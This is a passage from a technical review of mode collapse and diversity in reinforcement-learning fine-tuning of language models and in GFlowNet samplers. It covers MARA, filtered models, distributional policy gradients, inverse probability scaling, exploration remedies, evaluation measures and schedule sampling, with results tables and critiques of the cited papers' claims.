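In the simplest test, a language model with 3 billion parameters had to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2, and got full reward for either. With ordinary training, all but one run ended up producing only one answer, usually 1, which was the starting model's more likely answer. Many of the MARA runs came close to an even split. This is better evidence that MARA helps than that the ordinary target caused the collapse. When rewards are equal, the ordinary target keeps the starting model's odds, so a perfectly trained policy would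 still have produced 2 sometimes, unless the starting model almost never did. Something in the training must also have contributed.

GX-Chen and colleagues next tested MARA on open-ended chat, with a reward model as the judge. They compared it with GRPO and with RLOO, another common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and used a second reward model for evaluation.

| Method | Test reward | Distinct answers out of 10 | Semantic diversity |
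|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the reward and 0.25 for the number of distinct answers, so only the forward-KL version has a noticeable lead in variety. Neither version beat GRPO on semantic diversity, which measures how far apart the answers are in meaning.

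They also added MARA to REINVENT, a leading reinforcement-learning method for generating molecules, with 10,000 reward evaluations per run. On a task that rewards binding and ease of synthesis, the number of different molecules scoring above 0.80 rose from 6,569 to 6,834. With a stricter synthesis rule, it rose from 5,433 to 5,635. MARA did not consistently find more chemically distinct groups. At two other settings of one of REINVENT's parameters, adding MARA gave the higher yield in only five of eight comparisons. The gain is small at best, perhaps because REINVENT was already producing thousands of different molecules.

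MARA's target also has a weakness, because it gives every string above the threshold the same probability, however unlikely the string is under the reference model. If ten well-written answers and a million garbled ones all pass the threshold, almost all of the target's probability goes to garbled answers. In practice, training may avoid this if it stops early or if the policy never samples the garbled strings. A strict threshold also helps, but only if the reward scores garbled answers lower than well-written ones.

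### Right-or-wrong rewards and the filtered model

When the reward is only 0 or 1, the target is the reference model with the wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this the *filtered model*. In the example, it gives 90% "kangaroo" and 10% "wombat". Of all the policies that are always right, the filtered model has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model.

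The filtered model is the limit of the KL-regularized target as λ falls to zero. Let a be the reference model's share of correct answers. The target probability of a correct answer is

π_ref(y) / (a + (1 − a)e^(−1/λ))

As λ shrinks, the second term in the denominator disappears and the probability approaches π_ref(y)/a. The probability of every wrong answer goes to zero.

The same algebra shows how λ relates to accuracy. A target that is right with probability μ needs

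1/λ = log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − a)/a)

Reaching 90% accuracy requires a λ of 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time. If it is already right 90% of the time, λ is infinite and no training is needed. Because the same λ gives different accuracies for different reference models, Dymetman suggests choosing the accuracy and calculating λ from it. The drawback is that someone has to estimate the reference model's accuracy first.

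At λ = 0 the filtered model loses its advantage, because always answering "kangaroo" scores as well as the 90:10 mixture. With any positive λ the mixture scores slightly higher, because its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.69, compared with 0.80 for the policy that always says "kangaroo". At λ = 0.001, keeping "wombat" adds about 0.0001 to the objective, while one extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.01, about a hundred times as much.

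This wouldn't matter if the network could represent the filtered model exactly. If it can't, it has to trade variety against accuracy, and a low λ favors accuracy. Dymetman argues that language models will often face this tradeoff. Memorizing one correct answer is easy, because the model needs only the right next word at each step. Keeping all the correct answers in their original proportions requires coordinated choices at every branch.

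Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three letters from an alphabet of three. A sequence is correct if its first and last letters match, which makes 9 of the 27 correct. The policy's choice of last letter depends only on the middle one, so it can't represent the filtered model. Training follows the exact gradient, without sampling noise.

| 1/λ | Entropy | Most common sequences |
|---|---|---|
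| 2 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over about 18 others |
| 5 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 10 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 100 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0. At low λ, the trained policy's total variation distance from it (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) is 0.67, while the best policy of this kind reaches about 0.37. The policy with the smallest *forward* KL from the filtered model stays varied, but it is right only 39% of the time, barely better than the starting model's 35%.

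The limits of the policy explain only part of the collapse. Such a policy can produce at most three sequences if it is always right, because each middle letter must determine both its neighbours. It could produce 000, 111 and 222 in their reference proportions. That would be as accurate as always producing 000 and closer to the reference model, so its objective is higher at every λ. The drop from nine sequences to three comes from the limited policy, but the drop from three to one seems to come from gradient ascent getting stuck.

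In another of Dymetman's experiments, the policy could see both earlier letters and so could represent the filtered model exactly, yet it still collapsed at low λ. Starting from a policy trained at a moderate λ largely prevented this. The target and the network were the same in both cases and only the training differed, so this is a clear exception to the view that the target determines the outcome.

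### Aiming at the filtered model directly

Another option is to keep the filtered model as the target and change the divergence. Reverse KL to the filtered model is unusable because it is infinite for any policy that gives wrong answers any probability. Forward KL is finite because a language model gives every correct answer some probability.

*Distributional policy gradients* minimize this forward KL. Tetiana Parshakova, Jean-Marc Andreoli and Marc Dymetman proposed the method in 2019, and *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) applied it to language models. Developers first specify a target distribution p. They then sample from the policy π, weight each sample y by p(y)/π(y) − 1, and take an ordinary policy-gradient step. Suppose the policy produces "kangaroo" 98% of the time and the other two answers 1% each. With the filtered model as the target, the weights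 are −0.08 for "kangaroo", +9 for "wombat" and −1 for "emu". Training therefore pushes the policy most strongly towards "wombat", the correct answer that it rarely produces.

This resembles reinforcement learning with p(y)/π(y) as the reward, but Korbak and colleagues point out that it doesn't maximize that reward. It couldn't, because the reward's average over the policy's own samples is 1 for every policy that covers the target. The method can also aim at properties of the whole distribution, such as half of all generated biographies being about women, which no score for a single text can express. Its main weakness is noise, since an answer the policy almost never gives can receive an enormous weight. Korbak and colleagues found that subtracting the 1 in the formula as a baseline made training more stable, especially with small batches.

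In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) extend the method to a family of divergences with a parameter, α, that ranges from forward KL at 0 to reverse KL at 1. Each sample gets the weight (p/π)^(1−α) − 1, capped at 10. At α = 0.25, the neglected "wombat" gets a weight of 4.6. At α = 0.999, "kangaroo" and "wombat" both get almost exactly 0 and "emu" gets −1, so the update only distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, like ordinary reinforcement learning.

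They tested this on proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 solvable problems, then sampled 256 attempts at each of 200 new ones. GRPO solved far more problems than the starting model on the first attempt, but the starting model solved more when each had 16 attempts per problem. On one problem, GRPO produced 16 identical proofs. At α = 0.25, the new method solved more problems within 256 attempts than any other method tested, and it also solved more on the first attempt than the starting model. At α = 0.999, it was about as accurate as GRPO on the first attempt and generally solved more problems when given many attempts.

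Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the divergence, not the target, causes the loss of diversity, which is almost the opposite of what GX-Chen and colleagues conclude. The main GRPO runs don't settle the disagreement, because they had no KL penalty and hence no unique target. But another run had a strong penalty (λ = 0.1), which makes its target very close to the filtered model. Even for a problem that the starting model solves once in a thousand attempts, this target puts 96% of its probability on correct answers. The run kept most of the starting model's coverage but improved only a few problems, so it ended far from its target. The α = 0.25 run had nearly the same target and did better at every number of attempts. That is good evidence that the divergence matters too, though it comes from one model and one task.

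Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also argue that researchers have overlooked other divergences as a way to stop models from getting worse at repeated attempts. According to Dymetman, the alternatives they tested improved results both on the first attempt and over many attempts. The two positions are compatible because GX-Chen and colleagues describe an ideal optimizer, and real ones fall short of it. However, no divergence will make a solution common if it is already rare in the filtered model.

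### Must reward maximization collapse?

Sinha and colleagues blame neither the KL penalty nor the choice of divergence, but the practice of maximizing average reward. Their theorem puts the feedback loop described earlier, in which the leader among equally good outcomes gets the biggest push, in terms of *gradient flow*, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps and no sampling noise. Each outcome i has an adjustable number z_i, and its probability p_i is proportional to exp(z_i). With a_i for the outcome's reward minus the average reward, gradient flow changes z_i at the rate p_i a_i. Since log(p_i/p_j) = z_i − z_j,

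d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

The equation is correct, but it does not imply either of the conclusions they draw from it, that the leader's odds grow exponentially or that collapse is inevitable regardless of the entropy bonus or KL penalty.

When two outcomes have reward 1 and a third has reward 0, the average reward is 1 − p₃. Both good outcomes therefore have an advantage of p₃, and the log of their odds changes at the rate p₃(p₁ − p₂). The more likely of the two pulls ahead, but this drift slows as training eliminates the third outcome. For small p₃, p₃ declines at a rate between 1.5p₃² and 2p₃², so it falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the training time. The rate of drift then also falls roughly as 1/t, so the log odds grow like log t and the odds grow only as a power of t. In the long run, that power is one half.

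This table follows the equations from a start of 33%, 27% and 40%:

| Time | Worthless outcome | Split between the good outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 55 : 45 |
| 70 | 1% | 68 : 32 |
| 600 | 0.1% | 81 : 19 |
| 5,600 | 0.01% | 92 : 8 |
| 500,000 | 0.0001% | 99 : 1 |

By the time the policy is 99% accurate, the weaker of the two good outcomes still has nearly a third of the probability. Reaching a 99-to-1 ratio between the two takes about 7,000 times as long. Sinha and colleagues argue as if the gap between the two pushes stayed constant or grew, but here it shrinks. The exponential claim also fails when the rewards are unequal, because with only two outcomes, the better one's odds eventually grow in proportion to time.

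So reward maximization does lead to collapse in this case, but slowly. Real runs often collapse much faster, perhaps because of noise in small batches or because outcomes share network weights, and the theorem leaves out both.

The claim about entropy bonuses is more clearly wrong. Sinha and colleagues say that their equation holds with a bonus as long as the objective is still expected return, but adding a bonus changes the objective. The reward r_i in the equation becomes r_i − λ log p_i, which gives rarer outcomes a larger bonus. If every outcome keeps a nonzero probability, the flow stops only where this quantity is the same for all of them, which makes p_i proportional to exp(r_i/λ). At λ = 0.1 the three outcomes end at 50%, 50% and 0.002%. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* shows that the regularized objective is strictly concave, so there is no second, collapsed optimum.

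A weaker claim survives. If the rewards differ slightly and λ is small, the optimum itself is nearly collapsed, as GX-Chen and colleagues show. A bonus can also reward the wrong kind of variety. Sinha and colleagues trained GRPO with an entropy bonus on a grid with two equally good outcomes, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. The trained policy almost always reached the first. A bonus for variety among paths does favour that outcome, but only by five to one. The best policy under this bonus would still have reached the second outcome 17% of the time.

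### Inverse probability scaling

Sinha and colleagues' remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by the probability that the policy produces it. Training treats this probability as a fixed number when it calculates the gradient. The factor p_i in the equation cancels, and z_i changes at the rate

r_i − p_i Σ r_k = (Σ r_k)(r_i/Σ r_k − p_i)

Each outcome's probability moves towards its share of the total reward, and the probabilities of two outcomes with equal reward move towards each other. Sinha and colleagues prove that the flow converges to this distribution, R(x)/Z, which is the GFlowNet target.

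They call the method *inverse probability scaling* and present it as a correction to reinforcement learning. It is also a distributional policy gradient. Its scaled reward r/p has the same form as the earlier method's weight, with the reward as the unnormalized target, and its flow is exactly gradient descent on the forward KL, multiplied by the total reward. Their contribution is mainly a new way to estimate p. Their algorithm, IPS-GRPO, is ordinary GRPO except that it divides each outcome's reward by that outcome's share of the sampled group, or by a minimum ε if the share is smaller.

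The first test, mentioned earlier, used the same kind of grid as the 2021 GFlowNet experiments. GRPO collapsed onto one of four peaks despite an entropy bonus. In two dimensions, FlowRL, which adapts a GFlowNet loss to language models, collapsed in the same way, while IPS-GRPO found all four. The paper reports the ℓ1 distance from the target, which is normally the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

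| Method | Two dimensions | Four dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.028 | 0.00052 |
| FlowRL | 0.028 | 0.00052 |
| IPS-GRPO | 0.003 | 0.00037 |

The distances reported in two dimensions appear to be averages per cell. A policy that always ends at a single peak of an 8-by-8 grid has a distance of 1.77, and dividing that by the 64 cells gives the reported 0.028. On the usual scale, where the maximum is 2, IPS-GRPO has a distance of 0.19, a large improvement on the roughly 1.8 of GRPO and FlowRL.

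The same conversion fails in four dimensions. A grid with eight positions per side has 4,096 cells, and 0.00052 times 4,096 is 2.13, which is above the maximum, so the grid must have been smaller or the scaling different. Either way, IPS-GRPO's error was 71% of GRPO's, so the correction helped much less on the harder grid.

FlowRL's failure is surprising because the method is meant to match a reward distribution. It may have failed because it was built for text, where only one path leads to each answer. Without a correction for the number of paths to each cell, even a perfectly trained sampler would put about 92% of its probability in the far corner of an 8-by-8 grid. If the FlowRL runs had no such correction, they were trained toward the wrong distribution, and their collapse is weak evidence about GFlowNet losses in general.

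The second test was HypoSpace, a benchmark in which a language model must propose as many explanations of some data as it can. The explanations are causal graphs, three-dimensional block structures or logical formulas, and the full list of valid ones is known. Sinha and colleagues trained Gemma-3 4B with a reward of 1 for each valid explanation and measured the share of all valid explanations that the model found.

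| Method | Causal graphs | Block structures | Logical formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These are the strongest results in the paper, and they fit the view that the target matters. All valid explanations earn the same reward, so GRPO's regularized target keeps their relative probabilities under the starting model, while inverse scaling makes those probabilities more equal. But the method is sensitive to its settings. On causal graphs, 43.9% was the best of 15 combinations of group size and ε, and the others ranged from 17.6% to 42.2%. With groups of four, the result was barely above GRPO's, presumably because four samples are too few to give a good estimate of how common an explanation is.

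The last test used molecules. Within 10,000 reward evaluations, IPS-GRPO found 7,371 different molecules that scored above 0.80, and REINVENT found 5,695. Above 0.85, the counts were 1,580 and 418. With the stricter synthesis rule and 5,000 evaluations, IPS-GRPO found 1,478 molecules above 0.80 and REINVENT found one.

Inverse scaling probably did not produce these gains. Each batch contained 64 molecules, and in a space this large nearly all of them are probably different. Each molecule then has an estimated probability of 1/64, so the method multiplies every reward by the same number and leaves their relative sizes unchanged. The comparison also lacks a run with plain GRPO, so the improvement may come from replacing REINVENT's learning algorithm.

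## Whether trained samplers reach their target

The 2021 guarantee requires zero loss on every path that the correct policy could take. Real training falls short of this, and paths that never appear in training add nothing to the measured loss, so a sampler can miss a mode without the loss showing it.

### How a low loss can hide a missing mode

Suppose there are only two objects, left and right, each with a reward of 1 and a single path leading to it. The target probability is 50% for each, and Z is 2. Now suppose the policy goes right only once in a million draws, and the network estimates Z at 1.

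- On the left path, Z times the forward probability is almost exactly 1, which matches the reward, so the trajectory-balance loss is practically zero.
- On the right path, Z times the forward probability is 0.000001 and the reward is 1, so the loss is (log 0.000001)², or about 191.

The right path comes up once in a million draws, so it adds only about 0.0002 to the average loss, and a batch of a thousand trajectories has a 99.9% chance of missing it. The loss therefore appears to have converged even though the sampler misses half of the target's probability.

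The wrong estimate of Z makes this possible. With the true value of 2, the left path would have a loss of 0.48 on every draw. Krichel, Malkin and colleagues prove in *On Generalization for Generative Flow Networks* (2024) that if Z is known, the total variation distance between the policy's paths and the target's is at most 0.71 times the fourth root of the average loss on the policy's own samples. An average loss of 0.0002 would then guarantee a distance below 0.09, whereas the distance in the example is 0.5. This guarantee is rarely available in practice because Z is almost never known.

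Training can also make the imbalance worse. *Boosted GFlowNets* (2025) describes a loop in which the policy finds the easy modes first and then draws most of its samples from them. Paths to harder modes come up so rarely that they barely affect the gradient. Larger batches help little, because the number of draws needed to reach a mode grows exponentially with the number of unlikely steps on the way (Younis, Viviano and colleagues, *Mixture of GFlowNets*, 2026).

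*Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (Malek, Laajil and colleagues, 2026) shows how slowly on-policy training can find a distant reward, using a chain of 100 states. At each state the policy either stops or moves on. Stopping at either end earns a reward of 101, and stopping anywhere else earns 1, so the correct policy stops at the start 101 times in 300. An untrained policy that stops half the time at every state would reach the far end about once in 10^30 attempts. On-policy trajectory balance found the far end after about 190,000 trajectories, presumably only because the small rewards along the chain had trained it to keep going, and it still hadn't converged after 200,000. Flattening the policy or adding random moves wasn't enough to fix this.

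### Sending the sampler where it is wrong

Malek and colleagues add a second GFlowNet, whose reward is the original reward plus λ times the main network's loss (this λ is not the regularization weight). The main network trains on trajectories from both networks. In the two-object example with λ = 1, the second network's reward would be 192 for the right object and 1 for the left. The bonus has no effect until the second network comes across the right object or generalizes from similar ones.

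They tested this on grids with a background reward of 0.0001 and compared it with plain on-policy training and with a method whose second sampler gets a bonus for novelty. Their distances appear to be per-cell averages, so the table shows them converted to the usual scale from 0 to 2.

| Grid | On-policy | Novelty bonus | Loss bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 1.50 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 128 × 128 | 1.50 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
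| 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 | 1.71 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 16 × 16 × 16 × 16 | 1.87 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

If a sampler reproduces only one of four equal corners, its distance from the target is 1.5. If it reproduces only one of sixteen, the distance is 1.875. With plain training, the sampler therefore seems to have stayed in a single corner on three of these five grids. Both kinds of bonus fixed this, and neither was clearly better.

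The loss bonus did better than the novelty bonus on strings of balanced parentheses. At length 16 it found 1,425 of the 1,430 valid strings, while on-policy training found 23. At length 48 the counts were 7,553 and 54. At length 24, on-policy training found more, 15,309 to 7,770, but probably only because the loss bonus's count came from half as many draws, although Malek and colleagues report 16,000 for every count. A perfectly even sampler would find about 15,400 of the 208,012 valid strings of that length in 16,000 draws and about 7,850 in 8,000, so both samplers were probably close to perfect. In a task with causal graphs, most of the differences between methods were smaller than the variation between runs.

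Other recent remedies choose their extra trajectories differently. *Avoid What You Know* objects to adding a loss to a reward, because the reward may be a physical quantity, such as binding strength, while the loss is a network's error. Its second sampler instead uses the ratio of Z times the main policy's probability of an object to the object's reward. The second sampler's target is zero where this ratio is above a threshold and a power of the reward elsewhere. *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* warns against letting the gradient account for how the policy changes its own training data, because the policy can then lower its measured loss by avoiding the regions where its errors are large. The paper derives an update that explores more widely without a second network. Many exploration methods require extra computation because they evaluate the policy several times per sample, as *Particle GFlowNets*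 (2026) notes.

Younis and colleagues train many GFlowNets at once and use a classifier to divide each object's reward among them, in shares that add up to 1. After training, a user picks a GFlowNet with probability proportional to its estimated Z and samples from it. If one GFlowNet learned only the left object in the earlier example and another learned only the right one, each would have a Z of 1, and the mixture would match the target exactly.

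On a plant-breeding task with 1,024 optima, 64 GFlowNets that divided the work and exchanged trajectories found 39% of the optima. With the same total number of trajectories, 64 independent GFlowNets found 31%, and 64 copies with shared gradients, which amount to one policy with a huge batch, found 20%. Dividing the work helped, but even the best method missed most of the optima. On a grid with tiny, isolated modes, no method gained from having more members, because the hard part was reaching any mode.

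### High rewards that training has already found

A sampler can also sample objects it has already found in the wrong proportions. *Pessimistic Backward Policy for GFlowNets* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two objects. The first has a reward of 1 and three paths leading to it, and the second has a reward of 1/2 and one path. Training has visited one path to each.

With a uniform backward policy, the visited path to the first object should carry a flow of 1/3, and the other two paths to that object should carry the rest. The path to the second object should carry 1/2. A policy can match the flows on both visited paths exactly and never take the other two. It then has zero loss on all its data, but makes the first object, the better one, 40% of the time instead of 67%. Sampling more from this policy would not correct the error, since every sample would follow one of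 the same two paths.

Jang and colleagues train the backward policy to maximize the probability of the paths already in the replay buffer, which doesn't change the final target. The visited path to the first object then carries nearly all of the reward of 1, and the odds return to about two to one.

On a 16-by-16-by-16 grid, Jang and colleagues' method found all the modes in each of three runs of 100,000 trajectories and approached the target faster than the alternatives. It also found more high-scoring molecules than other backward policies, with similar variety. Gritsaev and colleagues later saw no significant gain over a uniform policy on the docking task, so the benefit may depend on the setup. The method does not help with objects that training has never found. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that it gives up some exploration, which could worsen results where good objects are hard to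 find.

### Errors that more exploration can't fix

Even with good coverage, some errors do more damage than others. da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, start from a correct network with total flow F(s₀) and send an extra flow δ through one step. Let D be the set of finished objects that this step can lead to, and π(x) the target probability of x. The total variation distance from the target then lies between

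δ/(F(s₀) + δ) × (1 − Σ π(x)) and δ/(F(s₀) + δ) × (1 − min π(x))

where the sum and the minimum run over D.

In a tree that branches in two at every step and ends in 1,024 objects with equal reward, doubling the flow into one of the first two branches puts the sampler between 0.17 and 0.33 from its target, depending on how the extra flow spreads out. Doubling the flow into a single finished object puts it only 0.001 away. Yet the detailed-balance loss on the faulty step is 0.48 in both cases if everything else balances.

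Da Silva and colleagues divide each step's loss by the number of finished objects it can lead to. This gives the early steps less weight, though we might expect them to need more. The change sped up training on two of four tasks, evolutionary trees and sets, and made little difference on the other two. They describe the choice as heuristic. It may work for the same reason as the extra weight that Bengio and colleagues gave to finished objects in 2021.

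Some distributions can't be represented by the network. GFlowNets that build graphs often use a *graph neural network*, which describes each node by repeatedly combining information from its neighbours. If two nodes get the same description, the network can't distinguish them. da Silva and colleagues demonstrated this with graphs of eight nodes, each with three neighbours. Adding one possible edge led to a graph with a reward of 0.1, and adding another instead led to a graph with a reward of 0.9. The policy could not distinguish the two additions, so it gave each a probability of 50%, and its error stayed at 0.4 throughout training.

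The paper's solution is to show the policy the graph that each step would produce, so that it can tell the two choices apart. With this change, the sampler reached its target. The paper also proves that an ordinary graph neural network can represent any distribution over trees if the sampler builds each tree one edge at a time. The researchers constructed the failures deliberately, so it isn't clear how often such cases occur in real molecules.

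### Why measures of success disagree

On a small problem, researchers can list every object and compute the sampler's distance from the target. On larger ones they need substitutes, each of which can mislead:

| Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Distance from the known target | Feasible only on small problems |
| Correlation of log probability with log reward | Can be perfect at the wrong sharpness, and depends on which objects the test includes |
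| Number of modes found | Depends on the number of draws, and a biased sampler may find more |
| Average reward of the best k objects | Favours samplers that are greedier than the target |

Holeczek, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowState*, interviewed GFlowNet developers at Mila, the Quebec institute where the method began. To check a sampler, they use a validation set of objects with known rewards. They estimate the probability of each object by running the backward policy from it several times, and correlate the log probabilities with the log rewards. The set should cover the full range of rewards, including low ones. If it has no objects from a mode that the sampler misses, the correlation won't show that the mode is missing.

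da Silva and colleagues propose a measure that takes small groups of objects and compares the sampler's odds within each group with the odds that the rewards imply. In the four-molecule example, A and C have rewards of 8 and 4, so they should split 67 to 33. A sampler that targets R² splits them 80 to 20, which is a distance of 0.13. Averaging over many groups gives *flow consistency in subgraphs*, which doesn't require Z. Its rank correlation with the true distance was 0.99 for sets and 0.90 for sequences, and it was up to a thousand times faster to compute. In their implementation, the groups come from batches sampled by a fixed policy. If this policy almost never reaches a mode either, the measure has the same blind spot as the loss.

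Da Silva and colleagues used the new measure to test two GFlowNet variants that lack the rule that the flow into a finished object must equal its reward. Without this rule, even a perfectly trained network samples in proportion to the reward times an arbitrary factor. Both variants still found more modes and higher top rewards than trajectory balance. They also scored 100% on the "accuracy" measure described earlier, which compares average rewards, while trajectory balance scored 94% on sets and 81% on multisets. Only the new measure showed that trajectory balance was close to its target and the variants were not. The researchers suspect that some published experiments with these variants had the same flaw.

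In *Controlling Exploration-Exploitation in GFlowNets via Markov Chain Perspectives*, Chen, Drapeau and colleagues (2026) describe α-GFN, which multiplies the forward probability of each step by α and the backward probability by 1 − α. At α = 0.5 the two factors cancel, leaving the usual loss. A higher α makes the policy concentrate sooner on steps that look good, and a lower α keeps it exploring.

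If every object takes the same number of steps, the learned flows can absorb the extra factors, so the exact solution is still proportional to reward. If lengths differ, the factors change the target. Chen and colleagues therefore begin with α away from 0.5 and gradually return it to 0.5. These are their results for the largest sets, averaged over five runs:

| Loss | Modes, standard | Modes, α-GFN | Rank correlation, standard | Rank correlation, α-GFN |
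|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance | 0 | 592 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Detailed balance | 0 | 356 | 0.984 | 0.945 |
| Detailed balance with partial rewards | 248 | 2,239 | 0.902 | 0.847 |

Standard trajectory balance had a nearly perfect rank correlation but found no modes. A correct proportional sampler could produce both results, because it will hardly ever draw a very good object if such objects are rare enough. But two accurate samplers with the same target should find similar numbers of modes, so at least one of the trajectory-balance versions must have been far from the target for part of its training. The correlations don't show this.

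The gains were smaller elsewhere. α-GFN found more modes in 21 of 25 bit-string settings. With molecules, it raised the number of modes from 9 to 25 for detailed balance with partial rewards, but only from 38 to 40 for trajectory balance, a difference within the variation between runs.

### Comparison with Markov chains

Training a GFlowNet is worthwhile only if it has some advantage over Markov chains, which need no training. *Benchmarking GFlowNets against MCMC* (Fard, 2025) compared GFlowNets with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm on grids with eight positions per side and a peak at every corner. Each GFlowNet trained for 3,000 rounds on batches of 2,048 trajectories. Metropolis–Hastings ran 2,048 chains, all starting from the same corner.

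In two and four dimensions, the chains found every peak almost immediately. The four-dimensional grid has only 4,096 cells, so 2,048 chains come close to an exhaustive search. The eight-dimensional grid has about 17 million cells and 256 peaks, and there the results depended on the width of the peaks:

| Method | Widest peaks (σ = 2) | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | Sharpest peaks (σ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
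| Detailed balance | 38 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Trajectory balance | 18 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Flow matching | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 8 | 16 | 15 | 11 |

Training a GFlowNet took about 1,500 seconds, while running the chains took less than 3. Fard concludes that a GFlowNet is worth the extra time only when the space is large and the reward is smooth enough to guide learning. When the reward has sharp peaks, the network rarely gets a useful signal, and the chains find more of the peaks.

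The conclusion is plausible, but counting peaks is a poor test of it. If the counts come from 2,048 draws, as the batch size suggests, even an exact sampler would find only about 18 peaks at the widest setting and 29 at the sharpest. These figures assume the lowest background reward in the study, and a higher background would reduce them. Detailed balance found more wide peaks than an exact sampler would, which suggests that it oversampled their centres. The experiment shows how well each method finds peaks, but not which one samples more accurately. The time comparison also leaves out the advantage of amortization.

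### When users want a greedier sampler

A sampler that draws objects exactly in proportion to their reward may still not give users what they want. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2023), in *Local Search GFlowNets*, argued that GFlowNets explore so widely that they sometimes produce too few high-reward objects. Their method adds a local search for better objects during training.

*QGFN* (2024) illustrates the problem with two doors. The left door leads to 100 more doors with a reward of 1 behind each, and the right door leads to a single reward of 100. The flow through both is 100, so a GFlowNet chooses each half the time, and half its draws have a reward of only 1. In a more realistic case, a million molecules score 0.9 and a dozen score 1. A proportional sampler would draw one of the dozen about once in 75,000 attempts. Raising the reward to a power β helps, but β would have to be about 108 for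 the dozen to make up half the draws. Values that high make training unstable and can collapse the sampler onto a few objects.

The method in *QGFN* leaves the GFlowNet's target alone and adds a second network, Q, which predicts the average reward that will follow each step. The user then combines the two when sampling, with a number p between 0 and 1 that sets the greediness:

- *p-greedy* takes the step with the highest predicted reward with probability p, and otherwise follows the GFlowNet.
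- *p-quantile* removes the fraction p of steps with the lowest predictions.
- *p-of-max* removes every step whose prediction is below p times the best one.

After training on the molecule task, 1,000 samples from each method gave these averages:

| Method | Mean reward | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance | 0.780 | 0.545 |
| Subtrajectory balance | 0.716 | 0.513 |
| p-greedy | 0.950 | 0.551 |
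| p-quantile | 0.955 | 0.509 |
| p-of-max | 0.969 | 0.514 |

The greedier samplers got much higher rewards with about the same variety. One reason may be that a flow adds up rewards, so a branch with many poor molecules can have as much flow as a branch with a few excellent ones, whereas Q predicts an average reward. In a separate test, taking steps that p-of-max would have removed led to much lower rewards, even though the GFlowNet had assigned those steps high probability.

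Users can change p or switch between the three variants without retraining. The best variant depends on the task. Removing a fixed share of steps worked well for molecules, where there are hundreds of choices and most are bad, but badly for RNA, where there are only five. Training also takes more compute because the method needs two networks. Since the combined sampler's target is no longer R(x)/Z, a close match to that distribution is no longer a sign that it works well.

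## Sampling plans, schedules and sequences of actions

A GFlowNet can build a plan the same way it builds a molecule. The partial objects are unfinished plans, each step adds an action, and the reward scores the completed plan. Unlike with a molecule, someone must then carry out the plan, often only once, and its actions may not have the expected effects.

### Building a schedule

Zhang and colleagues introduced the log-partition variance loss to sample schedules for computing jobs. A job consists of operations, some of which depend on the results of others. A schedule specifies which of several identical processors runs each operation, and in what order.

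- The state is a partial schedule, which lists the operations placed so far on each processor.
- An action takes an operation whose inputs are all in the schedule already and adds it to the end of one processor's queue.
- The reward of a complete schedule x is exp((U(x) − m)/σ). U is the speedup, meaning the job's running time on one processor divided by its running time under the schedule. Subtracting m, the number of processors, doesn't change the probabilities. The temperature σ is 1/β.

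Zhang and colleagues sample with σ = 0.005 (β = 200), which makes a schedule with a speedup of 3.2 about 500 million times as likely as one with a speedup of 3.1. When they used the speedup itself as the reward, they needed far too many samples to find a fast schedule.

Many orders of construction can give the same schedule. Suppose a job has eight independent operations. A schedule that runs four on each of two processors can be built in 70 ways, by interleaving the two queues, but a schedule that runs all eight on one processor in a given order can be built in only one way. Without the usual correction from the backward policy, the first schedule would be 70 times as likely as the second at equal reward.

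In some plans the order of the actions matters, so each sequence should count as a separate object. Recording the whole history in the state does this and turns the graph into a tree. Jiralerspong, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Expected flow networks in stochastic environments and two-player zero-sum games*, note that this multiplies the reward of each end state by the number of paths to it. They add that users may want this in games, where the route can matter as much as the result.

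### Testing a hundred schedules

Running every candidate schedule on the intended hardware would take too long, so Zhang and colleagues train on a cost model that is faster to evaluate. It assumes that running times are known exactly and that data moves between processors instantly. After training, they draw 1,000 schedules, keep the 100 that the cost model rates highest, and run those on the intended hardware to find the fastest.

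Their experiments used three more detailed simulations as the target, rather than physical hardware. One had inaccurate running times, one had limited bandwidth between processors, and one had long delays before each transfer. They compared the GFlowNet with list scheduling (a standard rule that produces a single schedule), a genetic algorithm and PPO. The table gives the speedups on four processors for a real job with about 78 operations.

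| Method | Cost model | Inaccurate times | Limited bandwidth | Long delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List scheduling | 3.23 | 2.75 | 1.02 | 1.74 |
| Genetic algorithm | 3.22 | 2.86 | 1.29 | 1.80 |
| PPO | 3.28 | 3.07 | 1.38 | 1.87 |
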